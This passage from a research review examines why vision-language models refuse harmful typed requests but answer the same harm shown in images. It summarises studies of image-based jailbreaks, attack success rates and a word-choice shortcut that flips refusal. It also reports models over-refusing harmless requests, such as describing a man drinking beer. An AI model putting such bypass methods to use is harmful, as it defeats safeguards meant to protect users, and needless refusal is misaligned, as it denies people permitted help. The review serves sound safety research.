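### Shared meaning inside the backbone

Even if image and text vectors start far apart, they could come to represent meaning in the same way as they pass through the model's layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's middle layers hold a shared space where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whatever their language or modality.

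For images, they took 1,000 photographs with captions and ran both through LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, a natively multimodal model. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the state for an image and the state for its caption, then subtracted the average similarity between mismatched images and captions. Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. They found a similar result in SALMONN, a speech and sound model, using 1,000 sound clips and labels such as "duck quacking".

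Because of the subtraction, this measure ignores anything all images have in common, so it tests c rather than s. It supports premise 2 only weakly for ordinary content, because an image can be closer to its own caption than to a random one and still be far from representing everything in the caption.

Wu and colleagues also checked individual image tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state at an earlier layer to find the closest word. They gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black images. In some middle layers, the colour's name was the closest word in the whole vocabulary a little over 20% of the time.

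To test whether the model uses this shared space, they changed its states directly. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours, overwrote the states of one colour with a vector made from the word for a third, and asked which colours the image contained. They used two colours because, with only one, the model might simply repeat the inserted word. Interventions using English words reliably changed the models' answers about images and sounds. A vector made from text can therefore stand in for part of an image, at least for something as simple as colour. None of these experiments involved harmful content or refusal.

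### When image content comes to resemble text

Premise 2 could also fail if image content takes on a text-like form only in late layers, after the layers that determine whether the model refuses. In the speech model that Foo and Lee studied, for example, ablation had a large effect at layer 16 of 28.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied this while trying to explain why models answer questions about images less accurately than the same questions about text. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In the counting task, for example, the model gets either a picture of several objects or a list of their names, and has to say how many bananas there are.

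For each version of each task, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance when they replace all other activity with activity from a different prompt. The image and text circuits shared only about 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero in the part that processes the picture or list, 12% in the part that processes the question, and 38% at the last token of the prompt, where the answer emerges.

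Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the two circuits to test whether different components still did the same job. Swapping the parts that handle the question or produce the answer made little difference, but when they swapped the parts that handle the picture and the list, performance fell to the level seen with randomly chosen components.

This result partly supports premise 2 and partly counts against it. Models process the content of an image differently from text, but at the last position, where they produce an answer, the components used for text can also be used for images. Studies of refusal mostly measure it at this same position. If refusal worked like answering a question about bananas, we would expect it to carry over to images fairly well.

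The timing results are less favourable, because image tokens came to closely resemble text tokens only in later layers, after the question's tokens had already drawn information from the image. Nikankin and colleagues measured this by comparing every image token with the most similar token in the matching text at each layer, and found that the similarity rose gradually. To test whether greater similarity in earlier layers would help, they ran each image through the model once, copied its token states from a later layer, and put them into an earlier layer in a second run. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text.

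Nikankin and colleagues report the best pair of layers for each case, which makes the gain look larger than it would with a pair fixed in advance. They also applied the intervention to text prompts, where the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement ranged from 0.3 points for recognising people and places in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for judging the mood of a scene in Pixtral. Late arrival remains a plausible guess for why refusal fails on images. Applying the same intervention to harmful images would test it, but they studied only harmless tasks.

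### The same harm as a caption and as an image

Xu, Pang and colleagues applied the idea to safety in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They argue that the hidden states for images drift away from those for text with the same meaning, so the layers responsible for refusal fail to detect the harm.

They collected 20,531 images that showed alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures, blood or pornography. LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, captioned each image so that the same content was available as text. They then asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content in either the image or the caption, and also gave the captions to each model's text backbone. Llama 2 7B judged whether the replies were toxic. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the models successfully defended against, for two of the seven topics.

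| Model | Topic | Backbone, caption | Multimodal model, caption | Multimodal model, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Guns | 52.5 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Alcohol | 32.5 | 32.0 | 0.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Guns | 39.5 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| InstructBLIP | Alcohol | 21.6 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Guns | 86.4 | 86.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Alcohol | 85.1 | 83.3 | 5.5 |

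Across the seven topics, the refusal rate for captions fell by at most 2.9 points from the backbone to the multimodal model. The refusal rate for images was never above 5.7%. Multimodal training seems to have left these models' refusal of text almost intact, so the erosion account can't explain most of the difference between captions and images here.

Next, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers that produce refusals. They selected captions that the models had refused and applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt. At every layer, they calculated how much the probability of each word had grown since the layer before:

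D = log [ P(word at layer j) / P(word at layer j−1) ]

They took refusal to begin at the first layer where the score of a word such as "sorry" grew more than that of any other word in the vocabulary. GPT-4o had already marked the harmful words in the caption, and the last token's attention to those words peaked at about the same layers. Blocking that attention five layers at a time reduced refusal most at these layers.

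The prompt in this step told the model to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic. The method may therefore have found the layers where the model follows that instruction, which need not be the ones where its safety training takes effect. The blocking experiment shows that the harmful words matter at these layers, but it can't distinguish following the instruction from the effect of safety training.

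Xu and colleagues then averaged the hidden states over all tokens of an image, did the same for its caption, and compared the two averages. At the refusal layers, their cosine similarity was clearly lower than the similarity that CLIP gives the same pairs. This comparison doesn't justify Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal layers can't properly capture the meaning of the image, because a cosine of 0.3 in CLIP doesn't mean the same thing as 0.3 in a language model. Wu and colleagues avoided absolute similarities because these are hard to interpret in spaces with so many dimensions.

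Finally, Xu and colleagues added the caption's average state to the state of every image token, again for five layers at a time. The models then defended against many more of the harmful images, especially when the state was added at the refusal layers. The text form of the content is therefore sufficient to trigger refusal at these layers, even with an image in the prompt. However, this result fits several of the accounts. The caption's state contains the harm in text form, but it also contains traces of particular harmful words, and adding any text state might undo a shift that images cause. Adding the state of a harmless caption would test for the shift.

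### Training image states to resemble text

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to encode images more like text. They call the method TGA, for text-guided alignment. It starts from the usual LLaVA training data and a Mistral 7B backbone. For each training image, a larger LLaVA model writes a caption, and a search system finds a related text in a collection of about 1.16 million. The training adds this term to the ordinary loss at every layer:

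−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(−[cos(I, C) − cos(R, C)]))

I, C and R are the average states of the image, its caption and the retrieved text. The first part moves I closer to C. The second part rewards the model when I is closer to C than R is, so that it doesn't simply copy the retrieved text. None of the training examples teach the model to refuse harmful images.

The table compares the trained model with LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same backbone, and with the backbone's own rate for captions.

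| Topic | Backbone, caption | LLaVA-1.6, image | TGA, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.5 | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| Blood | 12.3 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 |
| Alcohol | 32.5 | 0.3 | 17.9 |
| Cigarettes | 22.6 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| Guns | 52.5 | 2.0 | 30.8 |
| Knives | 45.9 | 1.2 | 29.4 |

With TGA, the rates for images reached 53 to 77% of the backbone's rates for captions, and scores on general image tasks stayed about the same. This is the best evidence for the encoding account among these experiments, because the training changed how the model represents images and a large part of the missing refusal came back.

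Retrieval may explain some of the TGA model's safety, but it can't explain all of it. The retrieved text is part of the prompt, and the collection includes 5,000 harmful texts, so a harmful picture may retrieve a harmful text that causes the model to refuse. TGA did work better with retrieval. But without retrieved texts it was still safer than LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 retrieved texts made little difference to its safety.

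A second doubt is whether the model learned to refuse the right things. In two examples, TGA declined to describe a man sipping a beer in a bar and a hand holding a cigarette. The backbone makes similar mistakes, refusing a third of the captions about alcohol, so TGA did transfer its behaviour faithfully. But describing a man with a beer does no harm, so a model that does it has not failed at safety. Most of the test has the same problem, because it consists of harmless questions about harmful images.

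The comparison is still informative, since the models did treat captions and images differently on the same task, but the captions may exaggerate the difference. A caption has to name the gun or the blood, while a photograph may show it in a corner, among many other things. Xu and colleagues list easily overlooked harmful objects among the main reasons TGA fails. They also trained an image classifier to filter the toxic images, as an upper bound for what any method could achieve, and it reached only 40.2%. If even a dedicated filter misses most of them, the images may be much less obviously harmful than their captions.

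Premise 1 fails for some of these images, but probably not for most. In the published examples, LLaVA-1.6 described a revolver, the bullets next to it and their likely calibre, but did not refuse.

All three models also came out by early 2024, before many developers gave much attention to safety training with images. Stronger safety training on text alone does not seem to remove the difference. When Xu and colleagues built a vision-language model on a backbone with additional safety training, it defended against only 3 to 11% of the images. In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, newer models refused 10 to 93% of harmful pictures under a neutral instruction. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but putting an image encoder in front of a language model clearly does not always lead to refusal rates close to zero.

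### Whether a smaller gap makes a model safer

If the encoding account is correct, models that represent images more like text should be safer. Yang and colleagues tested this on several open models related to LLaVA. They measured the gap between image and text representations with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which compares the average position and spread of image tokens with those of text tokens at each layer, then takes the logarithm of the summed differences. Despite its name, a higher MIR means that the two sets of tokens are further apart. They measured safety with 750 harmful requests from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a related photograph from a web search.

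After fine-tuning, the correlation between MIR and the share of unsafe replies was 0.71. Yang and colleagues also measured MIR after the first training stage, before fine-tuning, and found that the gap was already there. This earlier measurement had a correlation of 0.78 with later unsafe replies and 0.93 with MIR after fine-tuning.

These figures come from only a few models. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and with five, about 0.88. The models are also not independent of each other. Two versions of LLaVA-7B have the same first-stage MIR (3.35), as do two versions of LLaVA-13B (2.69). The 13B models also have larger backbones, and ShareGPT4V, which has an even lower MIR, was trained on better captions. Either difference could make a model safer even if the gap has no effect.

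Training the same model with a smaller gap gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues did this with REGAP, which adds a penalty during the first training stage equal to the average squared distance between all image vectors and all caption vectors at the backbone's input. The table shows the percentage of replies that were unsafe. "Text only" is the backbone, Vicuna 7B, without images.

| Test | Text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B-LoRA | With REGAP |
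|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, original images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| HADES, photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FigStep, rendered text | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

REGAP made the model safer on average, so the correlation is probably not pure coincidence. But it removed only 5.6 points of the 38-point difference between the model and its backbone. Yang and colleagues also tried the same model with two image encoders that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial images, and these gave slightly larger average improvements (6.2 and 6.5 points). An improvement of this size is not specific to closing the gap.

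It is also doubtful that REGAP acts on the content of images. For one image vector f and caption vectors t₁ to tₙ with average t̄, the penalty can be rewritten as

(1/n) Σ ‖f − tᵢ‖² = ‖f − t̄‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖tᵢ − t̄‖²

The last term does not depend on the image, so the penalty pulls every vector of an image towards the same point, the average of its caption's word vectors. This moves the image vectors together towards the text, which mostly changes s. It does little to match particular parts of an image with particular words.

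The results in the table fit this reading. REGAP helped most on HADES, where the typed text states the harm ("Describe the best way to abandon a pet in a secluded area"). It hardly helped LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, where the typed text is harmless and the model has to read the harm in the image to refuse. On this evidence, REGAP corrects a displacement (premise 4) more than an encoding problem (premise 2).

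The drops are larger but less clear for two other models, both of which Yang and colleagues trained on reduced data. ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5 to 30.6%, including a drop of almost 12 points on FigStep, which does not fit the pattern. MiniGPT-4's fell from 54.4 to 30.1%, but this figure covers only HADES because the model couldn't follow the instructions in the other tests.

They also tried to close the gap deeper in the network. On the HADES photographs, a penalty on the first three layers lowered unsafe replies from 68.3% to 63.2%, and a penalty on the last layer lowered them to 63.5%. The penalty at the input lowered them further, to 52.0%. If refusal fails because of how the middle layers encode images, we might expect a deeper penalty to work better than one at the input. However, only the connector learns at this stage, and it may be too far from the deeper layers to control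 them well.

### Replacing image vectors with words

Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, propose a more specific version of the encoding account. Each text token enters the backbone as one of a fixed set of vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, while an image vector can take any value. Ding and colleagues suggest that safety training covered only the fixed set, so image vectors are outliers and bypass the learned refusal.

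They replaced every image vector with the most similar word vector, so the model received the image as a string of words. Their examples include offensive images that turned into related harmful words. They tested four models on the 265 harmful items of the SPA-VL benchmark and on 100 items from VLSafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies before and after the replacement.

| Model | SPA-VL | VLSafe |
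|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0 → 39.3 | 78 → 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.8 → 24.9 | 61 → 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.8 → 35.1 | 77 → 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.6 → 21.5 | 15 → 7 |

The replacement reduced unsafe replies in every case, by as much as 38 points, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But it also discards much of what the image shows, so the models could have given fewer unsafe replies because they no longer understood the image well enough to give a useful harmful answer. To rule this out, we would need to know how well the models still understood the images and how often they refused. If the wording account is true, turning an image into harmful words would also increase refusal.

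Even if the effect is real, it may come from moving the vectors closer to text rather than from the fixed set. Mixing several word vectors into one could separate these explanations, because the result is close to text but matches no token. The fixed-set explanation also applies only to the backbone's input. After the first layer, the state at a typed word depends on the words before it and is no longer one of a fixed set, so the middle layers work with continuous states even for text.

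Results from newer models provide a stronger objection. All the images in Li and colleagues' tests entered the backbone as vectors outside the vocabulary, yet Qwen3.5-9B refused every harmful request shown as text in an image. D'Incà and colleagues also steer multimodal models along refusal directions computed from text, which relies on image and text states having something in common. Image vectors can therefore represent harmful content in a form that leads to refusal. An encoding account of these models has to explain why the same model refuses a request written in an image more often than a picture of the act.

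## Missing training examples and damage from multimodal training

The encoding account is about how a finished model represents images, while two other accounts are about how the model was trained. According to the coverage account, the examples that teach a model to refuse include few harmful images or recordings. According to the erosion account, premise 3 is false because image training damaged the refusal learned from text.

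The coverage explanation can be true alongside any of the others, because it leaves open what goes wrong inside the model. Suppose every image moves the hidden state away from refusal. The model might still have learned to refuse if its safety data had included enough harmful images. In that case, the model answers because of the shift, and training never corrected the problem because those examples were missing.

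Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, write that the shortage of multimodal safety data is a common but incomplete explanation for why a model that refuses typed requests fails on the same requests in another form. Safety data never contains every harmful sentence, yet models refuse many sentences they have never seen. Guo and colleagues also made three models safer on images by changing their hidden states, without further training, so a lack of examples can't be the only obstacle.

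The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Coverage explanation | Erosion account |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of typed requests after image training | No reason to fall | Falls below the backbone's rate |
| A model with a frozen backbone | Still has a gap | Has no gap |
| Protecting or restoring refusal of text | Little effect on images | Refusal of images recovers too |

### What image training does to refusal of typed requests

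In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text-only requests to three vision-language models and to the original language models they were built from. The requests included harmful instructions from AdvBench, first as written and then with an added instruction to begin the reply with a phrase of agreement. They also included XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo. Refusals were identified by matching keywords. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered.

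| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench, added instruction | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (backbone) | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Vicuna 13B (backbone) | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 83.2 |
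| Llama 2 7B Chat (backbone) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

All three vision-language models refused less than their backbones. In the two LLaVA models, refusal rates fell by 2 to 3 points on plain AdvBench requests, but by 9 and 24 points with the added instruction. The models also answered more of the safe questions. Image training may therefore have made them less likely to refuse any request, rather than worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

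One reason for the loss is that LLaVA's training data contained harmful material. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, flagged 247 examples, including explicit sexual material and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Zong and colleagues removed these examples and retrained the models. The "cleaned data" rows show the results. Cleaning undid less than half of the 24-point rise in the 13B model and only part of the loss in the 7B model. Zong and colleagues note that Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples, so the remaining loss could still come from harmful data.

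Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the data more strictly, removing unsafe text with a newer version of Llama Guard and unsafe pictures with an image classifier. They then used LLaVA's training method to turn Llama 2 7B Chat into a vision-language model. Its attack success rate on typed requests rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on the SorryBench benchmark, from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which focuses on jailbreaks, and from 10.4% to 54.4% across both benchmarks. The model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%, so the damage was not a general loss of ability.

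In the results of Xu and colleagues described earlier, refusal of harmful captions fell much less, by at most 2.9 points across three models. The kind of request may explain part of the disagreement. Refusal of plainly worded harmful text fell only slightly in those models and in LLaVA, while the largest losses came from prompts that pressured the model to comply. MiniGPT-v2 is an exception, since its refusal of plain requests fell by 19 points. Image training can weaken refusal of text, but how much depends on the model and on how hard the test is.

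### Whether the damage explains the failure on images

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the damage from multimodal training looks far too small to explain the failure on images. The model answered 6.5% of the typed requests in AdvBench but 90.4% of the requests rendered as images in FigStep. The two benchmarks contain different requests, but a 3-point loss on text can hardly account for an 84-point difference.

The model that Lee and colleagues trained lost much more on text, and its attack success rate on three image benchmarks was 96.2%. That rate is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues report 97.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same three benchmarks, but Yang and colleagues found that 30 to 36% of replies from a version of that model were unsafe on one of them, MM-SafetyBench. The two studies judged replies by different methods. Comparisons between models that Lee and colleagues scored in the same way are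 more reliable than the rates themselves.

In one such comparison, Lee and colleagues directly tested the erosion account by freezing layers 6 to 14 during image training, because earlier research on text models had linked refusal to these layers. The table shows attack success rates for the resulting model and for models with other layers frozen.

| Frozen layers | Typed requests | Image benchmarks |
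|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3 | 98.4 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6 | 97.9 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped, although the hidden states in deeper layers had changed more during training. Freezing these layers lowered attack success by 17 points on typed requests and by 6 points on images. If damage to refusal were the main reason refusal fails on images, we would expect a larger improvement there. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the safety knowledge the model kept applies only to text. The test isn't conclusive, because freezing recovered only about a third of what the backbone had lost on text. A model with a completely frozen backbone gives a cleaner test, because training can't erode its refusal of typed requests.

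Erosion could also contribute to the failure on images without changing the refusal rate on typed requests. In the toy model from earlier, the typed burglary request had a coordinate of 8.0 along the refusal direction, and the model refused above 5.3. If image training lowers the coordinate to 6.5, the model still refuses the typed request. But suppose a photograph of the request has a coordinate 2 points lower than the typed version. Before the damage, the photograph's coordinate would have been 6.0 and the model would have refused, but now it is 4.5 and the model answers. The results for LLaVA with the added instruction suggest hidden damage of this kind. A continuous measure such as Foo and Lee's margin G could detect it before the refusal rate changes.

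Training can also damage a model's behaviour on images while leaving its behaviour on text intact. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples that paired a photograph of a face with a question and a racist answer. They then asked the model unrelated, harmless questions, 150 in text alone and 250 about ordinary photographs. Another model rated the replies from 0 to 100 for misalignment (how harmful or prejudiced they were), and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three replies to each question.

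Gulati and Raval used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. With a large set (rank 128), the score was 41.2 on text and 70.7 on images. With the smallest set (rank 8), it was 1.2 on text and 39.1 on images. They report the same image score, with the same margin of error, for a model trained on 10% harmful data, so one of the two values may be a mistake.

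The damage in this experiment probably showed mainly on images because every training example contained an image, which made the image questions more similar to the training data, and because some of the added weights were in the image encoder, which has no effect on typed questions. The experiment used deliberately harmful data and did not measure refusal, so it provides little evidence of how much damage ordinary image training causes. But given this result, intact refusal of text does not prove that image training did no damage.

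### Safety training on text, tested on images

If the coverage explanation is right, adding harmful images to the safety data should help. Such images are scarce, so several researchers have tested whether more safety training on text alone is enough.

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on written refusals to typed requests, and Lee and colleagues gave another vision-language model preference training with text only. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used a different method, called unlearning. Their training on harmful prompts and answers has three parts:

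- It lowers the probability of the harmful answer.
- It raises the probability of a refusal such as "I cannot assist with this".
- On harmless prompts, it penalises any difference between the new model's predictions and the original model's.

They changed only the language backbone and used no images. The table shows attack success rates before and after each kind of training.

| Study | Training on text | Tested on text | Tested on images |
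|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuning on refusals | 78.3 → 8.9 | 90.4 → 87.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, Tulu-2-VL | Preference training | 64.7 → 40.9 | 95.4 → 90.8 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unlearning | 16.2 → 6.0 | 75.7 → 7.5 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6-7B | Unlearning | 12.2 → 5.9 | 54.9 → 2.1 |

For text, the first row uses AdvBench with the added instruction, the second uses the two benchmarks described earlier, and the last two use PKU-SafeRLHF. The image tests are FigStep, the three image benchmarks, and Jailbreak in Pieces.

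The first two studies found that safety training on text hardly carried over to images, while the third found that it carried over almost completely. But a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that the unlearned models refused. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied two other unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B. With one, attack success on harmful requests fell to 1.3%, but 94% of the replies were irrelevant and only 5% were refusals. With the other, irrelevant replies and refusals each made up about half.

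The models of Chakraborty and colleagues do seem to have refused, because their training included refusals as a target. On Jailbreak in Pieces, 91% of LLaVA-1.5's replies contained no stock refusal phrase before unlearning, compared with 8% afterwards. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs stayed at about 68%, so it didn't reject images in general. But ordinary questions aren't requests for instructions, so a model that had learned to refuse any request for steps involving an object in a picture would get the same score. A test with harmless objects would be needed to rule this out.

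Unlearning may carry over to images because it makes the harmful answer less likely, and that answer is text whether the request arrives as text or as an image. If so, we can learn little from the result about whether the model recognises harm in images. But preference training also makes the worse reply less likely, and it carried over poorly in the second study. The studies used different models, data and tests, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not include ordinary fine-tuning on text, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to unlearning itself.

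They also compared their method with training on images and text together:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals, FigStep images | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals, JailBreakV images | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Training with images from FigStep, a small dataset whose images contain only rendered text, worked worse than training with text. With the more varied images of JailBreakV, even ordinary fine-tuning came close to text-only unlearning, though this may be partly because the models were tested on a subset of the same dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the safety data matters more than whether it includes images.

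A result from Zong and colleagues supports this view. One part of their test set pairs a harmless image with a typed harmful instruction about it. Fine-tuning on text hardly helped here either, and the model still answered 85.1% of these requests, down from 87.5%. The harm is in the typed text, so a lack of harmful images can't explain the failure. The text data may not have covered this kind of request well, or adding an image may have weakened a refusal that the model would have given to the text alone.

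### Safety training on images, tested on text

Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset has 2,000 training images. The 977 harmful images each come with one instruction and a reply that explains what is wrong. The 1,023 harmless images each come with a safe instruction and a harmful one. About half of the harmful examples teach the model to refuse harmful text paired with a harmless image, so VLGuard does not test the effect of training on harmful images alone.

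Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5's usual training data, where it made up 0.3% of the second-stage examples. In the 7B model, the attack success rate on FigStep fell from 90.4% to zero. The rate on typed requests also fell, from 78.3% to 10.6% on AdvBench with the added instruction and from 26.5% to 4.0% on the unsafe XSTest questions.

Lee and colleagues did the same with their model based on Llama 2 and got a different result for text. Attack success fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on images but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on typed requests. Most of that average comes from WildJailbreak, which was particularly hard for this model. When they used VLGuard in a separate stage after image training, attack success fell to 0.7% on both images and typed requests, but the model also refused 73% of the safe XSTest questions, close to the 68% that the original Llama 2 refused.

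The extra stage also lowered the model's accuracy on MME, a test of perception and reasoning, from 61% to 2%. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The model must often have refused or replied in a form the scoring did not accept.

Lee and colleagues argue that safety training and image training are difficult to combine because they pull the model in different directions. But they also averaged the weights of their safety-tuned model and a model with extra image training, in a ratio of 4 to 6. The merged model had attack success rates of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, and it averaged 61.6% on three image tests, compared with 64.3% before safety training. The effects of both kinds of training can evidently coexist in one model, even if the two interfere with each other during training.

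Preference training gives the clearest comparison between text-only and image data. As we saw, training on text alone lowered attack success by 24 points on text and only 5 points on images. Training the same model on SPA-VL, a set of image questions with better and worse replies, lowered it by 45 points on text (to 19.5%) and 81 points on images (to 14.0%). This difference fits the coverage explanation, because SPA-VL pairs images with typed questions and so gives the model practice with both kinds of input. But the two datasets also differ in content, so the images may not be the only reason for the larger drops.

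### What the model learns from image safety data

Attack success can fall sharply even if the model hasn't learned to respond to harm in images. Chen and colleagues found that the typed questions in VLGuard contain a shortcut. One opening word appears in more than 80% of the safe questions, while another appears only in unsafe ones, so a model can score well by using the first word.

They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B after VLGuard training. The attack success rate was 0.2% on the original unsafe questions. Rephrasing each question once to begin with the word typical of safe questions raised it to 25%, and trying three such versions and counting any success raised it to 55%. Paraphrases without that word had little effect. The shortcut also made the model refuse safe questions. Its refusal rate on them rose from 4.5% to 92% when they began with the word typical of unsafe questions.

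These results cast doubt on one of the more encouraging findings about VLGuard. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy-related examples from a sample of the training data, and the resulting model still rejected every privacy-related image in the test. They take this as a sign that safety training generalises to new kinds of harm. But if the privacy questions have the same style as the other unsafe questions, the shortcut would produce the same result. A test of what the model has learned about images would need to keep the typed question fixed and change only the picture.

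### From images to audio and video

Another way to test coverage is to train a multimodal model on harmful images and then test it on recordings. Guo and colleagues report such results for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B after fine-tuning on VLGuard and, separately, after preference training on SPA-VL, neither of which contains audio or video. The table gives attack success rates on Omni-SafetyBench.

| Input | Original model | VLGuard fine-tuning | SPA-VL preference training |
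|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.1 | 34.1 | 63.2 |
| Audio | 56.6 | 37.4 | 45.8 |
| Audio with text | 48.8 | 21.0 | 35.2 |
| Video | 65.6 | 72.8 | 88.6 |

Both kinds of training made the model safer on audio, although VLGuard fine-tuning helped much less on audio than on images (19 points compared with 48). A second audio benchmark, AudioJailBench, showed a similar change, from 49.6% to 20.8% with VLGuard and to 31.8% with SPA-VL. The simplest version of the coverage explanation, that a model needs examples from each modality, doesn't predict this improvement. Either the model learned something about harm that applies to both images and sound, or it became more inclined to refuse in general.

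Attack success on video rose by 7 points with VLGuard and by 23 with SPA-VL, whereas a general increase in refusal should have made the model safer on video too. The rise is surprising because a video consists of images and so seems closer to the training data than an audio recording. The results come from one small model, and without separate counts of refusals and harmful answers, we can't tell whether it refused less or gave more harmful detail when it answered.

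## Whether an image moves the model away from refusal

According to the displacement account, the image itself moves the hidden state across the refusal boundary, so a model could answer a harmful request even though it kept the refusal it learned from text and took in the image's content. This would make premise 4 false. The account fits the blank-canvas results for LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, which became much more permissive, but not the results for the models that became stricter.

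Researchers who examined hidden states agree that an image shifts them but disagree about how. Different researchers describe three effects, each of which needs its own evidence: a general shift away from text, a shift towards "safe", and a loss of the distance between inputs the model refuses and inputs it answers.

### Three ways an image could move the state

In the toy model from earlier, refusal depends only on the coordinate along the refusal direction u = (0.6, 0.8), and the boundary is at 5.3. Each state also has a coordinate along v = (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to u. The table lists the u coordinate first, then the v coordinate. The top row shows the typed requests, and the other rows show what could happen when the same requests arrive as photographs.

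| | Burglary request | Painting request | Distance along u | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | (8, 1) | (3, 1) | 5 | Refuses burglary, answers painting |
| General shift | (8, 7) | (3, 7) | 5 | Refuses burglary, answers painting |
| Shift towards "safe" | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | 5 | Answers both |
| Lost separation | (5.1, 7) | (4.9, 7) | 0.2 | Answers both |

A general shift moves the photographs' states out of the region where text states lie. The toy model still refuses, because its rule ignores v. A real model might not, because safety training on text did not train its later layers on states outside that region. A plot that shows image states far from text states is therefore not enough without evidence that the distance weakens refusal.

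The shift towards "safe" is the shift of −3 from the earlier example. The two requests are as far apart as before, but the model answers both. When separation is lost, the photographs have almost the same refusal coordinate. A boundary at 5.0 would still divide this pair, but real requests vary by much more than 0.2, so no boundary would reliably divide harmful photographs from harmless ones.

Re-centring subtracts the average displacement from every image state. For the shift towards "safe", that average is (−3, 0), and subtracting it returns both photographs to the coordinates of the typed requests. For lost separation, the average is (−0.5, 6), and subtracting it gives (5.6, 1) and (5.4, 1), so the model refuses to explain how to paint a door as well as how to break into a house. Re-centring therefore corrects a constant shift but can't restore a lost difference, at least at the layer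 where we apply it.

### A shift out of the text region

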